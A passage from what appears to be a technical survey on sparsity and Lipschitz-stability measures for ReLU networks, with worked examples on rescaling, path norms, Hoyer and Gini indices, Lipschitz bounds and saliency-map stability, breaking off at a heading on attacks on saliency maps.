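Lederer (2022), in *Statistical Guarantees for Sparse Deep Learning*, distinguishes connection sparsity, where few connections are non-zero, from node sparsity, where few units are active. Connection sparsity uses the ℓ1 norm, and node sparsity uses the column group norm. Lederer regards node sparsity as the weaker assumption because the remaining units may be highly connected. For example, a network with ten units per layer and no zero weights is small, but each unit still depends on all the units in earlier layers. Connection sparsity can also remove a unit if all of its connections are zero.

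The effect of a norm also depends on the layer. In a network with one hidden layer and one output, W₂ is a single row, so each of its columns holds one weight and the column group norm equals the ℓ1 norm. An ℓ1 penalty on W₂ therefore removes whole hidden units. *The Efficacy of L₁ Regularization in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2020) similarly uses the penalty on the output layer to deal with excess units and the penalty on the input layer to deal with redundant inputs.

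The experiments with human readers and with circuits varied the number of features, operations or non-zero weights. None varied a norm, so they support norms as measures of interpretability only to the extent that a low norm coincides with a low count.

### Rescaling a hidden unit

For any positive c, ReLU(ct) = c·ReLU(t). Dividing all the weights into a hidden unit by c and multiplying all the weights out of it by c therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. In the example network, take the first hidden unit and c = 10:

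W₁ = [[0.3, 0], [0, 4]] and W₂ = [10, 1], so that f(x) = 10·ReLU(0.3x₁) + ReLU(4x₂).

This is the same function as before, and both ℓ0 counts are still 2. But the first layer's ℓ1 norm has fallen from 7 to 4.3, and the second's has risen from 2 to 11. By this measure the first layer has become sparser and the second less sparse, although a reader still has the same four weights to trace.

A limit on ‖W₁‖₁ alone therefore does not constrain what the network computes. Dividing W₁ by 1,000 and multiplying W₂ by 1,000 reduces ‖W₁‖₁ to 0.007, and a larger factor would meet any positive limit. The product of the layers' norms stays at 14 under this rescaling, but it can change when units are rescaled by different factors. In the version with c = 10 for one unit only, the product is 47.3.

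The same freedom to rescale weights affects comparisons between two networks. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, point out that rescaling can make the ordinary ℓp distance between two sets of weights arbitrarily large without changing either network's function. Any bound based on that distance can then be arbitrarily pessimistic.

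Rescaling also changes what a penalty does during training. Weight decay, a common penalty, is the sum of the squares of all the weights. In linear regression it shrinks coefficients without setting them to zero. Parhi and Nowak (2023), in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*, explain why ReLU networks behave differently. Among the rescaled versions of a hidden unit with incoming weights w and outgoing weights v, the penalty is lowest where the two vectors have equal length. At that point, half the sum of squares equals ‖w‖₂‖v‖₂. For the first unit of the example network, with weights 3 and 1, half the sum of squares is 5. Rescaling both weights to √3 lowers it to 3.

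Training with weight decay thus amounts to penalising the sum of ‖w‖₂‖v‖₂ over the hidden units, at least with one hidden layer. The norms are not squared, so the penalty acts like a group norm and tends to remove whole units. It does little to make the connections of the remaining units sparse, and these units can still use every input.

Greater depth can lower the penalty's exponent p below 1. According to *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices* (2024), linear networks of depth L that fit the data with the smallest sum of squared weights produce linear models that minimise an ℓp quasi-norm with p = 2/L. This is easy to check when each feature has its own chain of L weights. If the weights must multiply to a, their smallest possible sum of squares is L|a|^(2/L), which is proportional to |a| for two layers and to √|a| for four. The argument does not apply in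 this simple form to fully connected networks, because their features share hidden units.

### Normalised layers and path norms

One remedy, used by Lederer, is to limit the ℓ1 norm of every layer except the last to 1 and penalise only the last. With ReLU, this excludes no functions, because scaling up the last layer can compensate for scaling down the others. Dividing the example's W₁ by 7 and multiplying W₂ by 7 gives norms of 1 and 14. The last layer's norm still depends on how the weights are balanced between units. The version with weights 0.3 and 10, for example, has norms of 1 and 47.3 after rescaling. Training with the penalty favours the balance that gives the smallest last-layer norm, which is about 13.93 for this function.

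Gonon and colleagues normalise unit by unit instead, so that the weights into each hidden unit have size 1. Both versions of the example network then become

W₁ = [[1, 0], [0, 1]] and W₂ = [3, 4],

and their norms agree. The price is that the first layer's ℓ1 norm is now just the number of hidden units with any input, here 2. It no longer gives any information about how sparse the connections are, because a normalised row with one weight of 1 and a normalised row with a hundred weights of 0.01 both add up to 1.

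A path norm does not require choosing a scale for each layer. It multiplies the weights along each path from an input to an output, then adds up the absolute values of the products. In the original example network, the path from x₁ through the first unit contributes 3 × 1 and the path from x₂ through the second contributes 4 × 1, for a total of 7. After the rescaling, the first path contributes 0.3 × 10, so the total is still 7. A large network has too many paths to list, but *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) shows that the norm can be computed in one pass through the network. For a fully connected network without biases, this means replacing every weight with its absolute value and feeding in a vector of ones.

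They compare the path norm with a product of layer norms that takes the largest row sum of absolute values in each layer. In the example network, the rescaling raises this product from 4 × 2 = 8 to 4 × 11 = 44. The product can be huge even when the path norm is zero, for example when one hidden unit has large incoming weights but no outgoing ones and another has the reverse. No signal gets through such a network, and only the path norm reflects this.

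The path norm is flawed as a definition of layer-wise sparsity because it gives one number for the whole network, so it cannot show which layer is sparse. It also sums the sizes of paths, so many small paths can have the same total as one large one.

### Where ℓ1 regularisation fails to find a sparse network

In their March 2026 survey *Rapture of the Deep*, Gribonval, Riccietti and colleagues ask how far the lessons from sparse linear models carry over to deep networks. They stress that ℓ1 regularisation does not always lead to sparsity and emphasise the role of rescaling in this and other problems.

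Splitting the first unit of the example network into two equal halves raises the ℓ0 count but leaves the path norm at 7, since the halves contribute 1.5 each. Minimising the path norm therefore does not favour merging them again. *Global Minimizers of ℓᵖ-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks* (Nakhleh and Nowak, 2025) describes a more serious case, in which the additional units change the function. It considers networks with one hidden layer that fit every training point exactly. With one input, the graph of such a network is a chain of straight pieces, and the path norm is the sum of the changes in slope, provided that no two units bend at the same point. If the data require the slope to rise from 0 to 2, one bend of 2 adds as much to the path norm as ten bends of 0.2. Some networks with the smallest path norm therefore have arbitrarily many units.

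Nakhleh and Nowak solve this by raising the size of each path product to a power p below 1 before adding. At p = ½, the penalty is 1.41 for the single bend and 4.47 for the ten small ones together, so the penalty favours fewer bends. They prove that, for one input and N data points, any minimiser with p below 1 needs at most N − 2 hidden units. For any number of inputs, there is a threshold p* below which every minimiser is also a sparsest network that fits the data. "Sparsest" means having the fewest non-zero input weights and biases among the units that affect the output.

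This strong result is hard to use because the threshold depends on the data and the proof gives no efficient way to calculate it. The guarantee also applies only to the global minimum. *Strong NP-Hardness for Sparse Optimization with Concave Penalty Functions* (2015) proves that, for a broad class of penalties that flatten out in this way, no polynomial-time method can even approximate the minimum well in general, unless P = NP. Nakhleh and Nowak's tests were small and used synthetic data. Setting p = 0.4 gave sparser networks than p = 0.7 or p = 1, and it found the true sparsest network in the problem with one input. The case of deep networks is still open.

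### Fixing the positions of the non-zero weights

Choosing in advance which weights may be non-zero makes sparse linear regression easy, since ordinary least squares then finds the best values. Gribonval and colleagues warn in their survey that the problem can still be NP-hard with more than one layer.

The proof is in Le, Riccietti and Gribonval (2021), *Spurious Valleys, NP-hardness, and Tractability of Sparse Matrix Factorization With Fixed Support*. They study how to approximate a matrix by a product of two matrices whose non-zero positions are given, which amounts to fitting a two-layer network without nonlinearities. They show that any method for this task could also solve a known NP-hard problem, filling in the missing entries of a matrix with a simple pattern. However, the hardness result applies only to solutions within 2⁻¹²(mn)⁻⁷ of the optimum for an m × n matrix, or about 2 ×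 10⁻¹⁸ for a 10 × 10 matrix. They concede that machine learning may not need such accuracy, and leave open whether coarser approximations are hard. They also identify families of non-zero positions for which an efficient algorithm exists.

Some choices of positions have a different problem, which is that no best network exists. Suppose that a two-layer linear network should swap its two inputs, so that W₂W₁ = [[0, 1], [1, 0]]. Suppose also that the top right entry of W₂ and the bottom left entry of W₁ must be zero. The top left entry of the product is then the product of two single weights. One of them has to be zero, which wipes out an entire row or column of the result. But the network can come as close as it likes with

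W₂ = [[1, 0], [1/ε, 1]] and W₁ = [[ε, 1], [0, −1/ε]].

The product is [[ε, 1], [1, 0]]. With ε = 0.001, the error is tiny, but two of the weights have magnitude 1,000. As ε approaches 0, each matrix still has three nonzero entries while its ℓ1 norm grows without limit.

Le, Riccietti and Gribonval (2023), in *Does a sparse ReLU network training problem always admit an optimum?*, prove that sparse ReLU networks can also lack an optimum, so training may make the weights grow without bound. The example network avoids this problem because it has one hidden layer and one output. With a limit on each layer's count of nonzero weights, such a network has an optimum for any finite training set under standard regression losses. For other architectures, penalising the size of the weights restores an optimum, but possibly one that fits the data badly. This is a good reason to state a norm limit along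 with a count, even if only the count matters to the reader.

### The Hoyer and Gini measures

Another way to deal with scale is to measure how unevenly the weights are distributed. For a matrix with N entries, the Hoyer measure is

(√N − ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂) / (√N − 1),

where w is the list of entries. It is 0 if all the entries have the same size and 1 if only one is non-zero. The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of wealth, sorts the absolute values from smallest to largest as c₁ ≤ ⋯ ≤ c_N and takes

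1 − 2 Σ_k (c_k/‖w‖₁)·(N − k + ½)/N.

The Gini index is also 0 when all entries are equal, and its largest value is 1 − 1/N. The entries of W₁ have sizes 0, 0, 3 and 4, so their ℓ1 norm is 7 and their Euclidean length is 5. The Hoyer measure is therefore (2 − 1.4)/(2 − 1) = 0.60, and the Gini index is 0.54. Multiplying the whole matrix by 10 does not change either value.

Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested fifteen measures against six axioms, most of which come from the study of wealth.

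- Robin Hood: moving some size from a larger entry to a smaller one, without reversing their order, lowers sparsity.
- Scaling: multiplying all entries by the same positive number changes nothing.
- Rising Tide: adding the same positive amount to every entry lowers sparsity, unless all entries are equal.
- Cloning: joining the list to an exact copy of itself changes nothing.
- Bill Gates: once an entry is large enough, making it larger still raises sparsity.
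- Babies: adding a zero raises sparsity.

Only the Gini index satisfies all six criteria. The ℓ1 norm fails Scaling, and it fails Robin Hood because a transfer leaves the total unchanged. The ℓ0 count also fails Robin Hood, since changing 3 and 4 to 3.5 and 3.5 still leaves two non-zero entries. The Hoyer measure fails Cloning because duplicating W₁'s entries lowers it from 0.60 to 0.46.

The axioms describe sparsity in signals better than they describe what a reader needs to understand a network. Adding an unconnected hidden unit to the example network puts two more zeros in W₁ and raises its Gini index from 0.54 to 0.69, although the reader has the same connections to trace. A matrix with no zeros can also have a high Gini index if a few of its weights are much larger than the rest.

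Nor do these measures solve the rescaling problem. They ignore the scale of a whole layer, but dividing one row of W₁ by 10 changes the proportions within it. The table gives the values for W₁ and W₂ before and after that change, and a single value for the path norm:

| Measure | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 count | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| ℓ1 norm | 7 and 2 | 4.3 and 11 |
| Row group norm | 7 and 1.41 | 4.3 and 10.05 |
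| Path norm | 7 | 7 |
| Hoyer measure | 0.60 and 0 | 0.93 and 0.77 |
| Gini index | 0.54 and 0 | 0.72 and 0.41 |

Both layers become sparser by the Hoyer and Gini measures, although the function stays the same. Applied to the four path products (3, 0, 0 and 4), the Hoyer measure is 0.60 and the Gini measure is 0.54 for both versions, but again there is no separate value for each layer.

### The same limits in statistical theory

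Statisticians use the same layer-wise limits to study generalisation, or how well a trained network predicts new data. Lederer proves bounds on the prediction error for networks with connection or node sparsity. For n training examples, l hidden layers and a single output, the bound for connection sparsity scales roughly as √(l/n) and depends on the network's width only through logarithms. The bound for node sparsity has an additional factor of the square root of the width, in line with its weaker assumption. Lederer aims for accurate prediction and mentions easier interpretation only as a possible side effect.

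*Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (Nong and Ledent, 2026) uses a separate ℓp quasi-norm for each layer, with p between 0 and 1 and chosen after training. The proof splits each weight matrix into a few large entries, which it handles by counting them, and many small ones, which it handles by their size. As p approaches zero, the main term becomes √((L/N)·Σ‖W_l‖₀), where L is the number of layers, N is the number of training examples and ‖W_l‖₀ is the number of non-zero weights in layer l. Older bounds use the total number of weights instead. For the digit classifier pruned from 26,432 weights to 539, the main term would be about seven times smaller, ignoring constants and logarithms.

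Bounds of this kind can be far larger than the errors networks make. When Gonon and colleagues calculated a path-norm bound for ResNet18, a standard image classifier, it was about 30 orders of magnitude too large. The bound was up to 13 orders of magnitude smaller for sparse versions of the network, but still too large to be useful for predicting the error.

Small weights also matter differently for the two purposes. In Nong and Ledent's approach, many tiny non-zero weights add little to the bound, because together they can change the output only slightly. A layer with 10,000 weights of 0.0001 has an ℓ1 norm of 1. Someone tracing the computation must still follow 10,000 connections or first show that removing them all would make no difference.

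## Stability as Lipschitz continuity of the output

A network is output-stable on a region Ω of its inputs, with constant K, if

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖_q ≤ K‖x − x′‖_p for all x and x′ in Ω,

where p and q indicate the norms for inputs and outputs. Splittgerber (2026), in *ExLipBaB*, calls the smallest such K the global Lipschitz constant if Ω is the whole input space, and the local constant if it is a smaller region. For a network with one output, only the input norm matters, and the constant is the largest dual norm of the gradient on Ω. The example network f(x) = ReLU(3x₁) + ReLU(4x₂) has these constants:

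| Input norm | All inputs | Inputs with x₂ < 0 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 (Euclidean) | 5 | 3 |
| ℓ∞ | 7 | 3 |
| ℓ1 | 4 | 3 |

Every ReLU network has a finite Lipschitz constant because it has finitely many linear pieces, so a claim of output stability should include the constant's value. That value depends on the scale of the output. Dividing the last layer's weights and biases by 100 divides the constant by 100 but does not change the decisions of a classifier that uses only the sign of the output.

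For a classifier, the Lipschitz constant matters relative to the margin, which is the distance between the output and the decision threshold. With margin m and constant K, the decision is the same for every input less than m/K away. Suppose an input is classified as "yes" when the example network's output exceeds 5. At (2, 1) the output is 10, so the margin is 5 and, with K = 5, the decision holds for every input less than a Euclidean distance of 1 away. The guarantee cannot extend further, because (1.4, 0.2) is exactly 1 away and gives an output of 5.

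### The product bound

An upper bound on the constant follows directly from the weights. Let h and h′ be the vectors that reach layer l from two different inputs. Multiplying both by W_l increases the distance between them by a factor of at most the spectral norm ‖W_l‖₂. A bias shifts both vectors equally and leaves the distance alone. ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1, so it does not move any pair of entries further apart, and the distance between the vectors cannot grow. Repeating this from the first layer to the last gives

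Lip(f) ≤ ‖W_L‖₂ ⋯ ‖W₂‖₂ ‖W₁‖₂,

where Lip(f) is the global constant in the Euclidean norm. The same argument works for any other nonlinearity with constant 1, such as tanh. The bound is cheap to compute, because repeatedly multiplying a vector by WᵀW and rescaling it to length 1 quickly gives a good estimate of the spectral norm.

In the example network, ‖W₁‖₂ = 4 and ‖W₂‖₂ = √2, so the bound is 4√2, about 5.66, while the true constant is 5. The bound is larger because W₁ stretches changes in x₂ most, and these affect only the second hidden unit, whereas W₂ has its greatest effect when both hidden units change equally.

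Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, show that the bound is exact only if these directions line up at every layer. If they are random and each matrix has a single dominant direction, every layer of ReLUs makes the bound too large by a factor of about π. With five weight matrices, that is already a factor of about 100. They also trained ReLU networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer, which are small enough for a grid search to find nearly the true constant:

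| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip bound | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

The paper's refinement, SeqLip, searches for the worst on-off pattern of ReLUs at each layer separately. Its estimate is tighter, but still over 100 times too large in the deepest network. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the product bound is about 36 million. A grid search is infeasible on a network that large, so the size of the error is unknown.

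### Rescaling and dead units

Rescaling a hidden unit can loosen the product bound. In the version of the example network whose first unit has weights 0.3 and 10, the bound rises to 4√101, about 40.2, while the true Lipschitz constant stays at 5. At (2, 1), the distance within which the bound guarantees that the decision will not change falls from 0.88 to 0.12. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* that every ReLU network has an equivalent version with an arbitrarily large product bound.

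Rescaling can also make the bound tighter. The version with W₁ = [[1, 0], [0, 1]] and W₂ = [3, 4] has spectral norms 1 and 5, so its product bound of 5 is exact. Rescaling rarely makes the bound exact for larger networks, but an optimiser can still search for the rescaling with the lowest bound.

Rescaling cannot correct the errors caused by units that never affect the output. Kuang and colleagues give the example y = ReLU(1000x) followed by z = ReLU(−1000y). Since y is never negative, z is always 0, so the true Lipschitz constant is 0, but the product bound is 1,000,000.

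### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

If a network has one hidden layer and every output weight is 1, its gradient at a given input is the sum of the rows of W₁ that belong to active units. Its Euclidean constant is therefore the length of the longest such sum. In the example network the rows are (3, 0) and (0, 4), and the possible sums have lengths 0, 3, 4 and 5. A network with n hidden units can have up to 2ⁿ such sums. Rows that point in different directions can cancel, so choosing the longest rows may not give the longest sum.

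Scaman and Virmaux use networks of this form to prove that computing the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. They start from a known NP-hard problem, maximising a convex quadratic function over a hypercube, and build a network whose constant gives the answer. They choose W₁ so that every on-off pattern occurs for some input.

The Lipschitz constant is also hard to approximate. Jordan and Dimakis show that, for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, it is hard to get even within a factor that grows almost linearly with the number of inputs. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard for every ℓp norm in networks with one hidden layer. With two hidden layers, approximating it within any fixed factor is also NP-hard.

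Computing the Lipschitz constant is only a little easier when a network has few inputs. A network with d inputs, L layers and n units per hidden layer has at most on the order of n^((L−1)d) linear regions, so one can in principle compute the gradient in each. With five inputs and one hidden layer of 100 units, this bound is already around 10 billion. Froese and colleagues show that enumerating the regions is essentially the best possible method, under a standard assumption in complexity theory.

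Some special cases are easier. If all weights after the first layer are non-negative, as in the example network, the output is a convex function of the input. Froese and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for such networks with the ℓ1 norm on the input. With the Euclidean norm, however, *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) finds that exact computation is intractable even for the simplest such networks, those without biases.

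### Tighter bounds and exact algorithms

These results concern the worst case, but small networks are often manageable. Splittgerber's algorithm divides the input space into parts by fixing units on or off, one at a time. It computes an upper bound on the gradient's size in each part and discards the part if that bound is smaller than the size of a gradient already found elsewhere. If stopped early, the algorithm still returns valid upper and lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant.

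The best-known approximation is LipSDP, from *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). It solves a convex optimisation problem to get an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, using the fact that ReLU never decreases and never rises faster than its input. For example, ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x) equals ReLU(x), which has constant 1. Bounding the two terms separately gives 3 + 2 = 5. Because neither term has a negative slope, the slope of their difference must lie between −2 and 3, which lowers the bound to 3.

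Splittgerber compared the methods on ReLU networks trained on small public datasets:

| Data and layer sizes | Product bound | LipSDP | Exact | Time for exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone: 9, 16, 16, 1 | 14.27 | 11.22 | 11.21 | 21 seconds |
| Wine: 11, 12, 12, 1 | 5.86 | 1.84 | 1.74 | 37 seconds |
| Bike sharing: 13, 20, 16, 8, 3 | 30,848 | 5,895 | 10,802 | 11 hours |

LipSDP was almost exact on the abalone network. On the bike-sharing network, it returned a number below the true Lipschitz constant, so the result was not an upper bound. Splittgerber attributes this to the software failing to converge. The exact algorithm had not finished after 12 hours on a wine network with two hidden layers of 24 units.

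LipSDP becomes slow for deep networks because its optimisation problem grows with depth. A newer method, ECLipsE, splits this into one small problem per layer, and *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) describes its bounds as nearly as tight as LipSDP's. Kuang and colleagues tested ECLipsE on a digit classifier with three layers and a width of 100. The product bound was 26.78, and ECLipsE reduced it to 17.88 in nearly five minutes. Searching for the best rescaling gave 21.94 in 31 seconds, over half of ECLipsE's improvement in about a tenth of the time.

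These approximations all ignore biases, which limits how tight they can be. For example, the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + b) is zero everywhere if b = 0, and otherwise has a slope of size 1 somewhere. A method that ignores b must therefore give a Lipschitz bound of at least 1, even when b = 0. Kuang and colleagues show that this error can grow in proportion to the width of a layer, and it can compound with depth.

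### Building 1-Lipschitz networks

Building a network whose Lipschitz constant cannot exceed a chosen value avoids the need to estimate the constant. A 1-Lipschitz network, for example, has a constant of at most 1, usually because every weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1.

- Spectral normalisation divides each matrix by its spectral norm. W₁ = [[3, 0], [0, 4]] becomes [[0.75, 0], [0, 1]], which still shrinks the first direction by a quarter. Over many layers, such shrinking can leave very little of the gradient.
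- Orthogonalisation replaces a square matrix with the nearest one that preserves all lengths. For W₁ this is the identity matrix.
- Almost-Orthogonal Layers divide column i of W by the square root of Σ_j |WᵀW|_ij. This is cheaper than full orthogonalisation and also turns W₁ into the identity matrix.
- Convex Potential Layers compute x − (2/‖W‖₂²)·W ReLU(Wᵀx + b), which has a constant of at most 1 for any W other than zero.

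ReLU is a poor fit for networks with limited spectral norms. The function |x| has Lipschitz constant 1, but writing it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) takes two matrices with spectral norm √2, for a product bound of 2. Splittgerber cites a proof that no ReLU network with a smaller product bound can learn |x|. Many 1-Lipschitz networks therefore use GroupSort, which sorts the entries of a vector within small groups. Sorting preserves the vector's length, and a GroupSort network can compute |x| with two matrices of spectral norm 1. For example, it can map x to (x/√2, −x/√2), sort the pair in descending order, and multiply by [1/√2, −1/√2]. Since GroupSort does not act on each entry separately, a network that uses it is not fully connected in the strict sense.

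The restriction can reduce accuracy. In *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues, 2022), a 1-Lipschitz network reached 67% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, compared with 75% for an ordinary network of the same design. Doubling the number of parameters raised this to 70%, which is consistent with theory that smooth fitting needs more parameters. Training also took three to six times as long.

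On easier tasks, limiting the Lipschitz constant may barely reduce accuracy. Kuang and colleagues trained digit classifiers with six methods and limits between 10 and 100, and test accuracy was always between 98.05% and 98.79%. Two of the methods add the product bound to the training loss as a penalty. Kuang and colleagues argue that this penalty also tightens the bound, because training can then reduce the slack between layers while leaving the function almost unchanged.

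### What a small constant tells a reader

Output stability is arguably an interpretability property because it means similar inputs receive similar predictions. If a person understands why the network gave one input a score of 10, and the Lipschitz constant guarantees that nearby inputs score between 9.9 and 10.1, the explanation should largely apply to them too.

The Lipschitz constant also limits the size of the input gradient, and hence of the saliency map. In the example network, the Euclidean constant of 5 means that the gradient's length is at most 5 at any input. The ℓ∞ constant of 7 means that the absolute values of the gradient's entries sum to at most 7. Without such a limit, a saliency map could have very large entries at some inputs, where a tiny change in one feature would change the prediction a lot.

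However, the Lipschitz constant does not limit how quickly the gradient changes direction. Moving from (0.01, −0.01) to (−0.01, 0.01) changes the example network's output only from 0.03 to 0.04, but rotates the gradient by 90 degrees, from (3, 0) to (0, 4). An explanation for one input may therefore not hold for a neighbouring input, even when the two predictions are nearly the same.

### Explanations from 1-Lipschitz networks

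In experiments, 1-Lipschitz networks tend to have better saliency maps. In *How Good is your Explanation?*, Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) compared them with ordinary networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They divided the data into five parts and trained five networks of each type, leaving out a different part each time. They then measured how differently the explanations from two networks of the same type ranked the pixels of the same image.

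The consistency score ReCo is high if two networks' explanations of an image are similar when both classify it correctly and different when only one does. It is 1 if a single threshold on the difference between explanations separates the two cases perfectly. When 1-Lipschitz networks replaced ordinary ones, ReCo rose from 0.15 to 0.81 for saliency maps and from 0.15 to 0.90 for SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image. It rose for six of the seven explanation methods and fell from 0.49 to 0.24 for the other, Grad-CAM++, which uses a network's internal layers. All the networks were about 78% accurate, so a difference in accuracy is unlikely to explain the results.

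These differences are large, but they concern consistency across retrained models, not stability to input changes. Fel and colleagues make this distinction. A network's saliency maps could change wildly between neighbouring images and still score highly if they changed the same way in every retrained copy.

Serrurier and colleagues measured how much explanations differ between nearby inputs. They trained 1-Lipschitz networks with a loss from optimal transport, the theory of the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. For two classes, the loss pushes the network's average outputs on them as far apart as the Lipschitz limit allows, and penalizes examples that are misclassified or too close to the boundary.

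They prove that, for a network that minimises this loss exactly, the gradient at x points along the line between x and its counterpart in the other class under the optimal transport plan. If the classes are far enough apart, moving from x to x − f(x)∇f(x) lands exactly on the decision boundary. The saliency map then gives the direction in which to change the image to change the decision. This result depends on the loss and does not hold for 1-Lipschitz networks in general.

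The table compares the saliency maps of these networks with those of ordinary networks. Instability is one minus the rank correlation between maps of nearby inputs, so lower is better. Fidelity is the correlation between the importance of a group of pixels in the map and the drop in the class score from setting those pixels to zero, so higher is better.

| Dataset | Instability: 1-Lipschitz | Instability: ordinary | Fidelity: 1-Lipschitz | Fidelity: ordinary |
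|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.246 | 0.034 |
| CelebA (moustache) | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.325 | 0.082 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.121 | 0.079 |
| ImageNet | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.147 | 0.049 |

The 1-Lipschitz networks did better on every dataset, but their maps were still not very stable. Their instability of 0.60 on ImageNet means that maps of nearby images had a rank correlation of only 0.40.

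It is also doubtful that the small constant caused the improvement. Dividing an ordinary network's output by its Lipschitz constant makes the network 1-Lipschitz but leaves the ranking of pixels in every saliency map unchanged, so the maps' instability and ReCo would stay the same. The benefit must come from something else in these networks, such as the orthogonal matrices, GroupSort or the transport loss. Serrurier and colleagues changed all three at once, so their comparison cannot separate the effects.

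Their maps also matched the parts of ImageNet photographs that people consider important more closely than the maps of over 100 other networks did. But a map that looks right to people does not necessarily help them understand the model. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) reports that saliency maps and similar methods were good enough to reveal biases to users in simple cases but were of little use to them in complex ones.

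### Constants for a single input or feature

A global constant reflects the part of the input space where the output changes fastest, which may be far from the input a person wants to understand. The per-input version takes Ω to be a ball of radius r around that input. In the example network, the Euclidean constant around (2, −1) is 3 for any radius up to 1, because x₂ never becomes positive in the ball, and 5 for any larger radius. Around (−1, −1) the constant is 0 for any radius up to 1, so no change of size 1 or less can affect the output.

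If no unit switches on or off within the ball, the network is linear there. The local constant is then the size of the gradient, and the saliency map at the centre is exactly right for every input in the ball. This guarantee is much stronger than a small constant alone provides, but in large networks it may hold only for very small balls.

Local constants are often easier to compute than global ones. For a GroupSort network trained on the wine data, Splittgerber found a global constant of 4.23 in about six minutes. With every input limited to between −0.1 and 0.1, the constant was 3.32 and took 5 seconds to compute. With limits of −0.4 and 0.4, it was 4.12 and took over two minutes. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) also uses local information to tighten approximate bounds for deeper networks.

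Another option is a separate constant for each input feature. If K_j is the largest absolute value of the derivative with respect to feature j, then

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ Σ_j K_j |x_j − x′_j|.

This is useful when the features have different units, such as years and dollars, because a single distance between inputs then means little. In the example network, K₁ = 3 and K₂ = 4. A method from Pintore and Després gives upper bounds for all the features at once by multiplying the matrices of absolute weights, as for the path norm. Here the product is [1, 1] × [[3, 0], [0, 4]] = [3, 4], so the bounds are exact. For a network with one output, these bounds add up to the path norm, which is therefore an upper bound on the ℓ∞ constant. The path norm can be larger than that constant because absolute values prevent positive and negative paths from cancelling.

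## Stability as Lipschitz continuity of the input gradient

A network with a single output is gradient-stable on a region Ω of its inputs, with constant K, if

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x′)‖₂ ≤ K‖x − x′‖₂ for all x and x′ in Ω.

The smallest such K is the network's gradient constant on Ω. Output stability limits how steep the function can be, while gradient stability limits how quickly its slope can change. The simplest saliency map is the input gradient, so K also limits how much the map can differ between neighbouring inputs. If K is 0.1, the maps of two inputs a distance of 1 apart differ by a vector of length at most 0.1.

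Smooth networks have an equivalent definition in terms of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Entry (i, j) of the Hessian H(x) is the rate at which the i-th entry of the gradient changes with feature j. A small step δ therefore changes the gradient by about H(x)δ, whose length is at most the spectral norm of H(x) times the length of δ. Adding up such steps along a straight line shows that, on a convex region, the gradient constant is the largest spectral norm of the Hessian there.

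The constant also limits the function's departure from linearity:

|f(x + δ) − f(x) − ∇f(x)ᵀδ| ≤ (K/2)‖δ‖₂².

A person who knows the output and the gradient at x can thus predict the output anywhere within distance r of x, with an error of at most Kr²/2. If K is zero, the function is affine (linear plus a constant) and its gradient is the same everywhere, so one saliency map explains every prediction.

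### Independence from output stability

Neither kind of stability implies the other. The function sin(kx)/k has slope cos(kx), which stays between −1 and 1, so its output constant is 1. Its second derivative is −k sin(kx), so its gradient constant is k. With k = 1,000, the output stays between −0.001 and 0.001, but the slope can swing from 1 to −1 when x moves by about 0.003. The function 1000x, by contrast, has an output constant of 1,000 and a gradient constant of 0.

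For the function sin(1000x)/1000, similar inputs receive almost identical predictions but can have completely different saliency maps. The saliency map of 1000x is the same for every input, although a tiny change in the input can change the prediction a lot.

### Why ReLU networks fail the definition

In the example network, f(x) = ReLU(3x₁) + ReLU(4x₂), the gradient jumps from (0, 4) to (3, 4) as x₁ crosses zero with x₂ positive. The inputs (−ε, 1) and (ε, 1) are 2ε apart and their gradients differ by 3, so K must be at least 3/(2ε). This bound grows without limit as ε shrinks, so no finite K works.

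The input gradient of a ReLU network has no finite Lipschitz constant unless the network is affine, because in any other ReLU network the gradient changes abruptly across at least one boundary between linear regions. Under the local version of the definition, the constant is 0 in a ball where the gradient never changes, and no finite constant exists in any other ball. The training method of Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola enlarges the regions with constant derivatives, and so enlarges the balls where the constant is 0.

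*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, lists Lipschitz stability and the weaker property of continuity as axioms, but notes that the raw gradient satisfies neither in practice. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) assumes a Lipschitz gradient in its proofs about attacks on single pixels, but states that ReLU networks satisfy this assumption only piecewise.

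The Hessian does not reveal this failure. ReLU's second derivative is zero everywhere except at its kink, where it does not exist, so software that computes the Hessian of a ReLU network normally returns a matrix of zeros, which would wrongly suggest that the gradient is perfectly stable.

### Attacks on saliency maps

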